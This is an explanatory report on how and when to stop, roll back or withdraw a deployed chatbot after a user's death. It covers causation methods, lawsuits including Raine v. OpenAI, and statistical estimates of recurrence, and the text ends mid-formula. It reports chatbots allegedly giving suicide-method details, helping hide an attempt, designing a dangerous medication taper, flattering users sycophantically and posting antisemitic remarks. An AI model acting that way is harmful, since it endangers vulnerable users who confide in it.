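# Whether to stop a deployed AI system after one severe harm to a user

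## What it means to stop a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that its developer has released for other people to use. The most familiar kind is the chatbot. Most chatbots run on a general-purpose AI model, so the same software drafts contracts, explains homework and talks with people about their private troubles. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 DoNews item relaying Bloomberg.

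Among that many people, some will suffer severe harm (death, or injury that is life-threatening or lasting) in any given week. In some of those cases, relatives will find conversations with the chatbot that seem to have played a part. Someone must then decide whether to keep the product running, restrict it or withdraw it, and later whether to bring it back. It is settled who makes these decisions, and on what grounds, for aircraft, medicines and cars, but not yet for AI.

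The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive. These allegations concern quite different failures of the same product, so a measure that would have helped in one case might have done nothing in the other.

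So far, AI companies have mostly made these decisions themselves. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to step in. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reported a request to restrict how OpenAI operates ChatGPT in Florida, while Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, described a request for an emergency order to halt its development. Restricting a service in one state is very different from halting a product's development, and part of the difficulty is that AI has no agreed vocabulary for stopping a system.

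### The words for a stop

*Stop-ship*, the broadest term, means a decision to halt supply or operation of a product until someone has dealt with a safety fault. Its nearest everyday equivalent comes from US car recalls. The National Automobile Dealers Association's *Recalls and 'Stop Sales'* describes "stop sale" and "stop operation" notices, which accompany a relatively small share of recalls. A stop-sale notice holds back unsold cars, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) a dealer who knows of a safety defect in a new car may generally sell it only after the defect has been remedied. A stop-operation notice covers cars people already drive. The distinction also applies to AI, since closing a chatbot to new customers would not protect existing ones.

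*Grounding* an aircraft type means ordering that it not fly until its maker and operators meet stated conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), allowed aircraft in the air to continue to their next planned landing but not to take off again. The agency could permit flights without passengers for storage, testing and repair, and the order was to stay in force until the FAA rescinded or modified it. European regulators had acted a day earlier with EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019).

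*Recall* is a formal duty to remedy a safety defect in products already in use, by repair, software update or removal. The products need not go back to the factory. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists a carmaker's options as repair, replacement or refund. Carmakers start most recalls before the agency gets involved. For medicines, the US rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, define a recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a product that breaks the law badly enough for the regulator to take legal action. A correction can be as small as a new label.

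*Withdrawal* is the removal of a product or model from availability, either temporarily or permanently. This term is the most likely to cause confusion because US medicines rules and the EU's AI Act use it differently. In the US rules, a "market withdrawal" is a mild measure for a minor violation or none at all, while in the AI Act, withdrawal is a serious measure. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "withdrawal" as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers already have. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people using the system for private, non-professional purposes, so the definition of recall doesn't quite fit a consumer chatbot. The two measures are also nearly the same for a chatbot that runs on its maker's own servers, because the maker can cut off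 new and existing users in the same way.

Companies have withdrawn AI models before. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, recall that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and that Meta pulled Galactica, a model that produced false statements, after three days. They worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once other businesses have built on it, since Tay and Galactica were too new for anyone to depend on them. They also point out that a developer cannot shut down an open model, because anyone can download its weights.

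*Rollback* means replacing a deployed version with an earlier one. When OpenAI removed a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025, it told users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that they were "now using an earlier version". A rollback keeps the service running, but it helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. When that is in doubt, O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing previous versions too.

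Medicines regulators mostly use the word *suspension*. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended a suspension in *Hydroxyprogesterone caproate-containing medicinal products* because it judged that the medicines' benefits no longer outweighed their risks. The word can also describe a company's own action. The Czech regulator SÚKL explains in *What do suspended deliveries to the market mean?* that marketing is suspended when the license holder temporarily stops supplying the distribution chain.

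| Field | Usual name of the stop | Who uses the name | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Grounding, or suspension of flight operations | FAA, EASA | Keeps every aircraft of the type out of passenger service |
| Medicines | Suspension | EMA, SÚKL | Halts supply of the medicine |
| Cars | Recall, sometimes with a "stop sale" or "stop operation" notice | NHTSA, NADA | Obliges the maker to remedy the defect; a notice also halts sales or driving |
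| AI | Rollback or shutdown; in EU law, withdrawal or recall | OpenAI, O'Brien and colleagues, European Commission | Replaces the version in use, or ends access to it |

### The layers of a deployed AI product

A chatbot has several layers that engineers can change separately and at very different speeds, though it looks like a single system to its user.

The lowest layer of the system is the model weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any text. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text and then adjusts it in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that post-training starts with fine-tuning the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then responds to prompts, its responses are scored using a set of reward signals, and training makes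 highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each update to the model behind ChatGPT needs new post-training and then a round of tests. OpenAI released five major updates in about a year.

The layer above the weights is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation. The company can edit this text in minutes. Filters are separate programs that check what the user writes or what the model produces, and block or redirect some of it. Engineers can tighten an existing filter quickly, but a filter for a new kind of danger may need training and testing. A company can also switch off features without changing the model. One such feature is memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. Companies sometimes have reason to switch a feature off. For example, OpenAI found that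 memory worsened the 2025 fault in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The outermost layer is the means of access. People reach the model through the company's own app, while other businesses connect their software to it through an application programming interface (API). A safeguard that exists only in the app, such as a reminder to take a break, does not protect someone who talks to the same model through another firm's product. Closing the API also has risks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to loss of life.

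OpenAI's response to a faulty update in April 2025 shows that some fixes take longer than others. The company finished releasing the update to its GPT-4o model on Friday, April 25. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see the problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The longer-term repair had barely begun by then. Fortune (2025) reported that fully curing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

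Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar experience that July, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and published the new prompt. The explanation may well be right, but it was also more convenient for xAI, since a prompt is far easier to replace than a model. Outsiders could read the new prompt but could not check whether the weights had contributed. The same month, xAI changed the prompt of its newer model, Grok 4, to stop it from looking up Musk's opinions before answering. That time the company conceded that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works"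 (quoted in The Decoder, 2025).

A change to the upper layers can therefore keep a fault in check within hours but leave its source in place. If the source is in the weights, the model still tends to produce the fault, and the new instruction or filter has to catch it every time.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot is stochastic, meaning it can give different outputs to the same input because part of its process is random. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely pick early in a reply can change the rest of the reply.

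Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one is chosen about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the less likely token rarer but doesn't rule it out. Even a setting that always picks the top token may not give identical replies, because tiny differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can change which token ranks first when scores are close.

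Randomness accounts for only part of the variation in a model's responses. Two people in the same kind of distress will use different words, have different earlier conversations and have different details stored in memory, all of which change the probability of each response before the model samples one. Retraining also changes these probabilities, making a bad response less likely. This is a weaker remedy than replacing a cracked part, which is much of the reason it is hard to call a model "fixed".

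### One design, many conversations

Safety regulators treat a fault in one machine as evidence that others of the same design may have it. The FAA noted that the two 737 MAX models shared "nearly identical design features". The FAA (2019) justified a separate directive on another Boeing fault by finding that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". NHTSA likewise looks for defects that may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture.

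The reasoning applies even more strongly to AI. Cars of one model can differ because a supplier delivered a bad batch of steel, but copies of a model's weights are identical, so a fault in them is present for every user of that version from the first day. But a company may serve several versions at once, and OpenAI tests candidate updates on a small number of users before release. The people at risk are therefore those who receive a particular combination of weights, prompt and features, who may be fewer than all account holders.

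But the fault appears in only some conversations, perhaps very few. If it produced a dangerous reply once in a million conversations, a team that ran 10,000 test conversations would have about a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous replies. If 1.2 billion people each held one conversation a week, the same fault would produce about 1,200 dangerous replies a week.

All users share the same design, so a single death may be the first visible sign of a danger to everyone, which is a reason to stop the system early. But conversations differ, so the death may instead have resulted from a combination of circumstances that will rarely recur. In that case, a full stop would take the product away from many people who would never have encountered the fault. The death alone cannot show which of these is true, and it may not even show that there was a fault.

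### The order of the decision

The first step is to determine whether the system contributed to the harm or whether the person would have come to it anyway. The second is to estimate how often the harm will happen again, which requires knowing the exposure (the amount of use over which harm could occur, counted in flights, doses, miles, users or conversations) and the background rate (how often the harm would occur among the same people without the product). Aviation, medicines and car regulators have all had to act on such estimates while they were still poor, and their thresholds for acting can be compared with what AI companies have done after severe harm to their users.

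Whoever wants to stop a system also needs the legal power to do so, and then has to choose how much of it to stop, from restricting some users to shutting it down completely. The next step is the remedy, the change that removes or contains the fault. The remedy has to work across the whole failure class, meaning every situation in which the same fault can produce the same kind of harm, not just in the conversation that came to light. The final step is return to service, the decision to let people use the product again, with any conditions attached, and to watch for a recurrence.

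A developer may have to stop a system before it knows what caused the harm. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX "pending further investigation" when it had evidence of similarities between the two crashes but a shared cause was still only a possibility.

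## Establishing whether the system contributed to the harm

When someone dies after using a chatbot, investigators have to judge whether the death would have happened anyway. The chatbot can have contributed without being the only cause or even the main one. Someone who had suicidal thoughts for years might still have been alive the next day if a conversation had gone differently. Medicine and aviation have established ways of judging cause from a single case, but they rely on someone securing the evidence early.

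### Preserving the evidence

Public records of fatal AI incidents often lack basic facts. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three incident databases and found well over 30 fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, most of them Teslas. In many cases it was unclear whether the car's Autopilot was on. Chatbots should be easier to investigate, since every message passes through the company's servers, but a transcript alone is not enough. Investigators also need to know which version of the model wrote each reply, what system prompt and temperature it ran with, what it had stored in memory about the user, and which messages the company's safety filters flagged. The company also has to keep the old weights, because nobody can test how that version behaved without them.

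*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that within six hours, developers secure the logs, record the versions, document the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and write down what the system did separately from what they think it means. Xiyue calls the proposal early-stage, and its main example is a model that may have produced a working hacking tool. A user's death is harder to investigate that quickly because the developer may not learn of it for months. Mathias Habib, the Lebanese 15-year-old whose father is suing OpenAI, died in April 2026. Lebanese police examined his devices, but his family told reporters that they heard nothing for three months, according to The San Francisco Focal. A company that routinely deletes old logs could lose the evidence in that time.

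Xiyue also worries that the developer sees the evidence first and has strong commercial reasons to settle quickly on a convenient explanation. Under the proposal, the developer would write a preliminary report that ranks the competing explanations, and an independent evaluator would have the access and expertise to challenge it. The public would learn only the basics, such as whether access to the system is paused and who is conducting the review.

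### Investigating without assigning blame

Aviation has independent evaluators of this kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, sets the rules for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened must protect the wreckage and the flight recorders. The manufacturer's experts can advise the investigators but do not run the inquiry. Courts can still decide who should pay in separate proceedings. US law goes further and keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

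Pilots and engineers talk more freely when accident investigation is kept separate from punishment. The separation also lets investigators recommend a change on evidence that would not win a lawsuit, and name several contributing causes without dividing the blame among them.

The public has mostly learned about deaths linked to chatbots through lawsuits. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private, which a voluntary inquiry cannot do. But each side presents the evidence that helps its case, and the company has good reason to avoid saying anything that resembles an admission.

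### How doctors judge a single case

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs the World Health Organization's drug safety database, publishes the WHO-UMC system of categories for judging such cases. For a reaction to count as "certain", it must follow the drug at a plausible interval, have no other plausible explanation and be a specific, recognizable medical event. It must also respond plausibly when the patient stops taking the drug (dechallenge) and, if necessary, return when the patient takes it again (rechallenge). A "probable" reaction needs no rechallenge, and other causes need only be unlikely. A reaction is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain it, and "unlikely" if the timing makes a connection improbable and other explanations are plausible.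 Two more categories cover cases that await further data and cases where the information is too poor to assess.

These categories leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. Naranjo, Busto, Sellers and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, tried to make that judgment more consistent with ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more means a "definite" reaction, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". For instance, the total drops by 1 point if another cause could have produced the reaction on its own, and rises by 2 if the assessor rules out such causes.

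| What the Naranjo question covers | Most points it can add | Use in a chatbot death |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conclusive reports of the same reaction | 1 | Usable once investigators have established other cases |
| Event came after the drug | 2 | Usable, but almost automatic for a regular user |
| Patient improved after stopping | 1 | Impossible |
| Event returned on taking the drug again | 2 | Impossible |
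| No alternative cause | 2 | Usable, and usually the main dispute |
| No return of the event on a placebo | 1 | Impossible |
| Toxic level of the drug in the blood | 1 | No real counterpart |
| Worse at higher doses | 1 | Usable with care, since distress can also cause heavier use |
| Similar reaction on an earlier exposure | 1 | Usable if the logs cover an earlier crisis |
| Objective confirmation of the event | 1 | Usable |

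The usable questions add up to 8 points, so a death linked to a chatbot could never score as "definite", however strongly the conversation implicated it. The WHO-UMC categories, applied literally, are stricter. Both "certain" and "probable" depend on what happens after the patient stops taking the drug, so a death can rate no higher than "possible".

*Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, a 2006 paper by Aronson and Hauben in the medical journal BMJ, argued that a report of a single patient can sometimes prove that a drug caused harm, without giving the drug again or using a comparison group. In these cases, the harm carries a physical trace of its cause. One example is a deposit in the patient's body that chemical analysis shows to consist of the drug. Another is an injury whose location or pattern only the drug could explain, such as damage exactly where a tablet had lodged. A chatbot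 leaves no trace in the body, but what it wrote can sometimes be matched just as closely to what the person did.

### Why timing proves so little

Timing is useful evidence for a medicine that few people take, but a chatbot with a billion users is a different matter. The World Health Organization (2025), in *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. A billion is a fair round number for ChatGPT's weekly users in 2026, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a figure of more than 900 million in February and the total has since passed 1.2 billion. If those users died by suicide at the world rate, and the chatbot had no effect on them at all, the expected number of deaths would be:

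1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year

That is about 1,700 deaths a week among people who had used the chatbot within the previous week or so. Even if each person used it on only one day in seven, about 13,000 people a year would die on a day when they had used it. Chatbot users are not a random sample of people, so their background death rate could well be higher or lower than assumed here, but even half the assumed rate would mean 45,000 deaths a year.

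The general rule for weighing such evidence comes from probability theory:

odds of a contribution after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the system contributed ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose a patient has one injection a year and collapses within a day of it. If the injection was harmless, the chance of the collapse falling in that day was about 1 in 365. If a harmful injection would always act within a day, the timing multiplies the odds that the injection caused the collapse by 365. For someone who uses a chatbot every day, the chance of use on the day of death is close to 1 whether or not the chatbot contributed, so the timing barely changes the odds that it did.

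Even a conversation about suicide is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to a user's death. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. WKBW, a television station in Buffalo, New York, put that at more than a million of an estimated 800 million users. These users are at much higher risk of suicide than average, which is partly why they have such conversations. If their risk were 50 times the world rate (an assumption for illustration), about 100 of them would die by suicide in a typical week even if the chatbot had no effect. The log is strong evidence only if it contains something more specific than a discussion of suicide.

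### Which tests work for a chatbot

The strongest evidence is a close match between what the chatbot wrote and what the person then did. In the epilepsy suit that Law360 reported, an investigator could check whether the log contains the alleged tapering schedule, whether the daughter's remaining pills show that she followed it, and whether she died of a seizure. If all three are true, the case would come close to Aronson and Hauben's conclusive cases. It still wouldn't be certain that the chatbot contributed to her death, because some people with epilepsy die suddenly while taking their medication as prescribed, and she might have reduced her dose without advice.

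The order of events within a conversation matters as much as the match. If the user proposed a plan and the chatbot repeated it, a match shows only that the chatbot failed to object. If the chatbot introduced an idea the user had not mentioned and the user later acted on it, the match is much stronger evidence. For example, the Habib complaint alleges that ChatGPT brought existential ideas into the boy's conversations unprompted. Investigators can check who introduced an idea only with the whole log, including earlier sessions and whatever the system had stored in memory.

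Engineers can replay the conversation, a test that medicine lacks, to get good evidence about why the chatbot wrote what it did. They load the same weights, prompt, settings and memory, feed in the conversation up to the critical message and generate the next reply many times. If 400 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, the reply that the user received was typical of that version in that situation. If none are, the true rate is probably below 0.3% (zero events in *n* trials put the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n*), and the user may have received a very rare reply. Replay works less well over a long conversation, because once a replayed reply differs from the original, the user's recorded next message may no longer make sense as an answer to it. Engineers can simulate the user from that point, but a simulation can't reliably show how this particular person would have reacted, so replay is poor evidence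 about why the person died.

Investigators cannot test withdrawal or re-exposure after a user has died, and deliberately re-exposing a survivor would be unethical. What happens after a survivor stops using the system can still provide some evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, alleges that months of ChatGPT use drove Mariah Hill and Garrett Works into psychosis, and that both are now recovering. If their symptoms eased soon after they stopped using it, that would support the group's claims, though treatment and time could produce the same improvement.

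Accounting for other possible causes remains the hardest part. According to Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, users in the current wave of lawsuits showed warning signs before they used a chatbot, and press coverage tends to reduce each death to a single explanation. The article also cites users who credit chatbots with saving their lives. Its warning against single explanations is sound, but its claim about earlier warning signs may not hold in every case. Habib's lawyers describe him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That is one side's account, and the Techdirt article points out that many people who die by suicide show few outward signs of distress. Even when there were earlier warning signs, a chatbot may have contributed to the death, just as a medicine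 that is dangerous only to people with weak hearts is still a cause of their deaths.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case depends on this problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks and later wrote to it about his mental health. The parents allege that in December 2024 he disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked about methods, and that ChatGPT responded with details. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. After he attempted suicide in March, it allegedly suggested a way to hide the signs. Adam's messages mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT's replies 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and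 Maria Raine accuse the company of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence.

OpenAI responded in a November 2025 court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company called the death a tragedy but said that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other serious risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal and reported in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

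Much of both accounts could be true. A boy with long-standing suicidal thoughts could have received many suggestions to seek help and also replies that made his death more likely. The totals each side cites don't settle the matter. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line may mention suicide, so the figure of 1,275 includes an unknown number of attempts to help. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* relates that the Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 may rest on a broader definition. The 377 flags are good evidence that OpenAI's systems could detect the danger, which matters for negligence, but they show less about what caused the death.

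The Naranjo questions are unhelpful here because the score does not account for what ChatGPT wrote. The death followed the use of ChatGPT (2 points) and undoubtedly occurred (1 point), for a total of 3. If Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts count as a sufficient alternative cause, the total falls to 2, or "possible". If an assessor ruled out every alternative cause, it would rise to 5, or "probable".

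The conversations are more informative. If the full transcripts confirm that ChatGPT gave Adam information that he lacked and then used, or helped him conceal an earlier attempt from people who might have stepped in, it probably contributed to his death despite his history. If they show instead that he already had the information and that ChatGPT kept steering him toward help, OpenAI's account would be stronger. Some uncertainty will remain either way. Reiley, whose daughter Sophie also confided in ChatGPT before her death, told WKBW that the family cannot know whether Sophie would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in a person. OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT, including the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, do not settle whether ChatGPT contributed, since a company can improve a product that did not cause a death.

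### Where the California cases stand

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together 12 suits, including Raine, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases and barred new motions over evidence until a coordination judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays the petitioners' breakdown of the first eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

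One of the petitioners' arguments for coordination was that their cases involved the same version of the same product. This could make part of causation easier to establish, because a court could examine the model's behavior once for all the cases. Each family would still have to show that this behavior contributed to their relative's death.

The number of suits has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on October 14, the same day that eight state attorneys general announced their own. The coordinated suits, which numbered 33 by December 1, are before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. A related federal suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is proceeding separately. A federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it because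 the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. If the families win this point, they will not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they will still have to prove causation. California law prevents an AI developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the developer can still contest causation and foreseeability with other evidence. The Raines sued in August 2025, and more than 15 months later the parties were still arguing over which body of law applies. A company would therefore have to decide whether to keep the model running or withdraw it long before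 a court established the cause.

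## Estimating how often the harm will recur

Once investigators conclude that a chatbot probably contributed to a user's death, the company needs to know how many more deaths to expect if it changes nothing. It can work out which death rates are consistent with a count of one. It can also rerun the conversation many times and measure how often the model fails.

### One death as a count

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If μ is the number of deaths to expect over a given amount of use, the probability of exactly *k* deaths is:

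P(*k*) = e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

After one death, the exact 95% interval for μ, the expected number of deaths, runs from 0.0253 to 5.5716, according to McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*. The upper limit is 220 times the lower one. If μ were at the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least one death would be only 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%.

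Dividing both limits by the exposure, here the number of conversations, turns them into rates, as StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* explains. An imaginary chatbot with 10 million users who each hold two conversations a week would handle 1 billion conversations in 50 weeks. If one user died in that time, the best single estimate would be one death per billion conversations, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as one in 40 billion or as high as one in 180 million. If use stayed the same, the company should expect between 0.03 and 5.6 deaths over the next 50 weeks.

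This interval assumes that someone chose the 50 weeks in advance. Often the first death prompts the count, so the period runs from the model's release to that death. The upper limit then falls to about 3.7, because at a higher rate someone would probably have died sooner.

A company also has earlier evidence, such as its experience with previous versions, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to include it. The usual choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which works roughly as if the company had already seen *a* deaths in *b* units of use. After *k* deaths in a further exposure *E*, the new average estimate is:

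(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *E*)

If exposure is measured in billions of conversations, an optimistic reviewer might start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, which gives an estimate of 0.1 deaths per billion. After one death in a billion conversations, the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 0.18. A pessimistic reviewer who starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 expects 5 deaths per billion, and the same evidence lowers that estimate to 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The two estimates initially differed by a factor of 50 and still differ by a factor of about nine. Because the estimate after a single death depends so heavily on the starting assumption, a company should write its assumption down before release, when it is not yet under pressure to explain a death.

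The same formula can account for doubt about the cause. If investigators estimate a probability *q* that the chatbot contributed to the death, after allowing for deaths that coincide with use by chance, the average estimate becomes (*a* + *q*)/(*b* + *E*). At *q* = 0.5, the optimistic reviewer's estimate rises only to 0.14.

### Choosing the exposure

Dividing the number of harms by all conversations gives a request for a recipe the same weight as a conversation about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) suggests how uneven the risk may be. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the 0.07% amounted to about 560,000 people.

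If the 0.15% figure also held for the imaginary chatbot, 15,000 of its users would have such a conversation each week. At one each, that makes 750,000 over the 50 weeks. The same death then produces very different rates:

| Exposure | Amount in 50 weeks | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1.8 million |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 40 billion to 1 in 180 million |
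| Conversations with people in crisis | 750,000 | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 30 million to 1 in 135,000 |

The rate per crisis conversation is usually a better basis for a forecast than the rate per user or per conversation, though a company that wants to reassure the public will be tempted to quote the rate per conversation. All three rates predict the same number of deaths as long as the users and their habits stay the same. But if the company signs up another 10 million people who mostly want help with spreadsheets, the rate per user predicts twice as many deaths, while the rate per crisis conversation predicts few extra. If it starts marketing the chatbot as a companion for lonely people, crisis conversations could multiply while total use barely grows, and the other two rates would then predict too few deaths.

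A chatbot with a very low average risk per user could still be dangerous to the people most likely to confide in it. If all of the risk falls on 0.15% of users, their risk is about 670 times the average (1/0.0015). If it all falls on the 0.07% with signs of psychosis or mania, their risk is about 1,400 times the average.

These percentages are uncertain. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and that any system sensitive enough to find such rare conversations also raises false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The system will also have missed some people who were in danger. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a November 2026 study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still relies on the estimate. Even if the true share were a third as large or three times as large, that error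 would be small compared with the 220-fold range that comes from having only one death.

The estimate also depends on whether it counts users, conversations or messages. OpenAI found indicators of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages, compared with 0.15% of users, even though the message count included implicit indicators. A single such conversation puts a user in the weekly figure, however many other messages that person sends. Some people also use chatbots so heavily that a conversation is a poor unit of risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 users, many of which showed signs of delusional thinking, and found about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. A harm that builds up over thousands of messages doesn't fit a model in which each conversation carries a small, independent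 risk.

### Deaths that surface late or never

The calculation so far assumes that the company hears of every death. Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg kept her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her therapist and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The case became public only because her family reportedly found the chat logs, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190* records. A family that cannot unlock a phone, or doesn't think to look, may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The company's own monitoring doesn't make up for this. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

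If only a fraction *r* of deaths become known, the limits for the true number are the original limits divided by *r*. Nobody knows *r* for chatbots. If it were one in ten, a single known death would be compatible with anything from 0.25 to 56 actual deaths.

Delay has a similar effect. Zane Shamblin died on July 25, 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued that November. The AI Incident Database (2025) added the case on November 8, 15 weeks after his death. If every case took that long to become known, a company counting deaths at week 50 could know only about those in the first 35 weeks, when its users held 700 million of the billion conversations.

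| Assumption | Deaths per billion conversations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Every death surfaces at once | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| Every death surfaces after 15 weeks | 0.036 to 8.0 |
| One death in ten surfaces, at once | 0.25 to 56 |
| One death in ten surfaces, after 15 weeks | 0.36 to 80 |

Under-reporting matters far more than delay for an established model, but delay can be decisive for a new one. Twenty weeks after release, only deaths from the first five weeks would be known, so a lack of reported deaths would be very weak evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI released five major updates in about a year, roughly ten weeks apart on average. At that pace, a company could replace a version before learning of the first death linked to it, and would then have to decide whether the newer version had the same fault.

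### Replaying the conversation

Replaying the conversation gives engineers more data than deaths alone, because they can generate as many replies as they need and count the dangerous ones. If 20 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, the 95% interval for the failure probability runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. This is far narrower than the interval from one death, but it applies only to the replayed conversation.

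To get from there to a number of deaths, the company needs three more quantities:

expected deaths = crisis conversations × share that resemble the fatal one × chance of a dangerous reply × chance that such a reply leads to death

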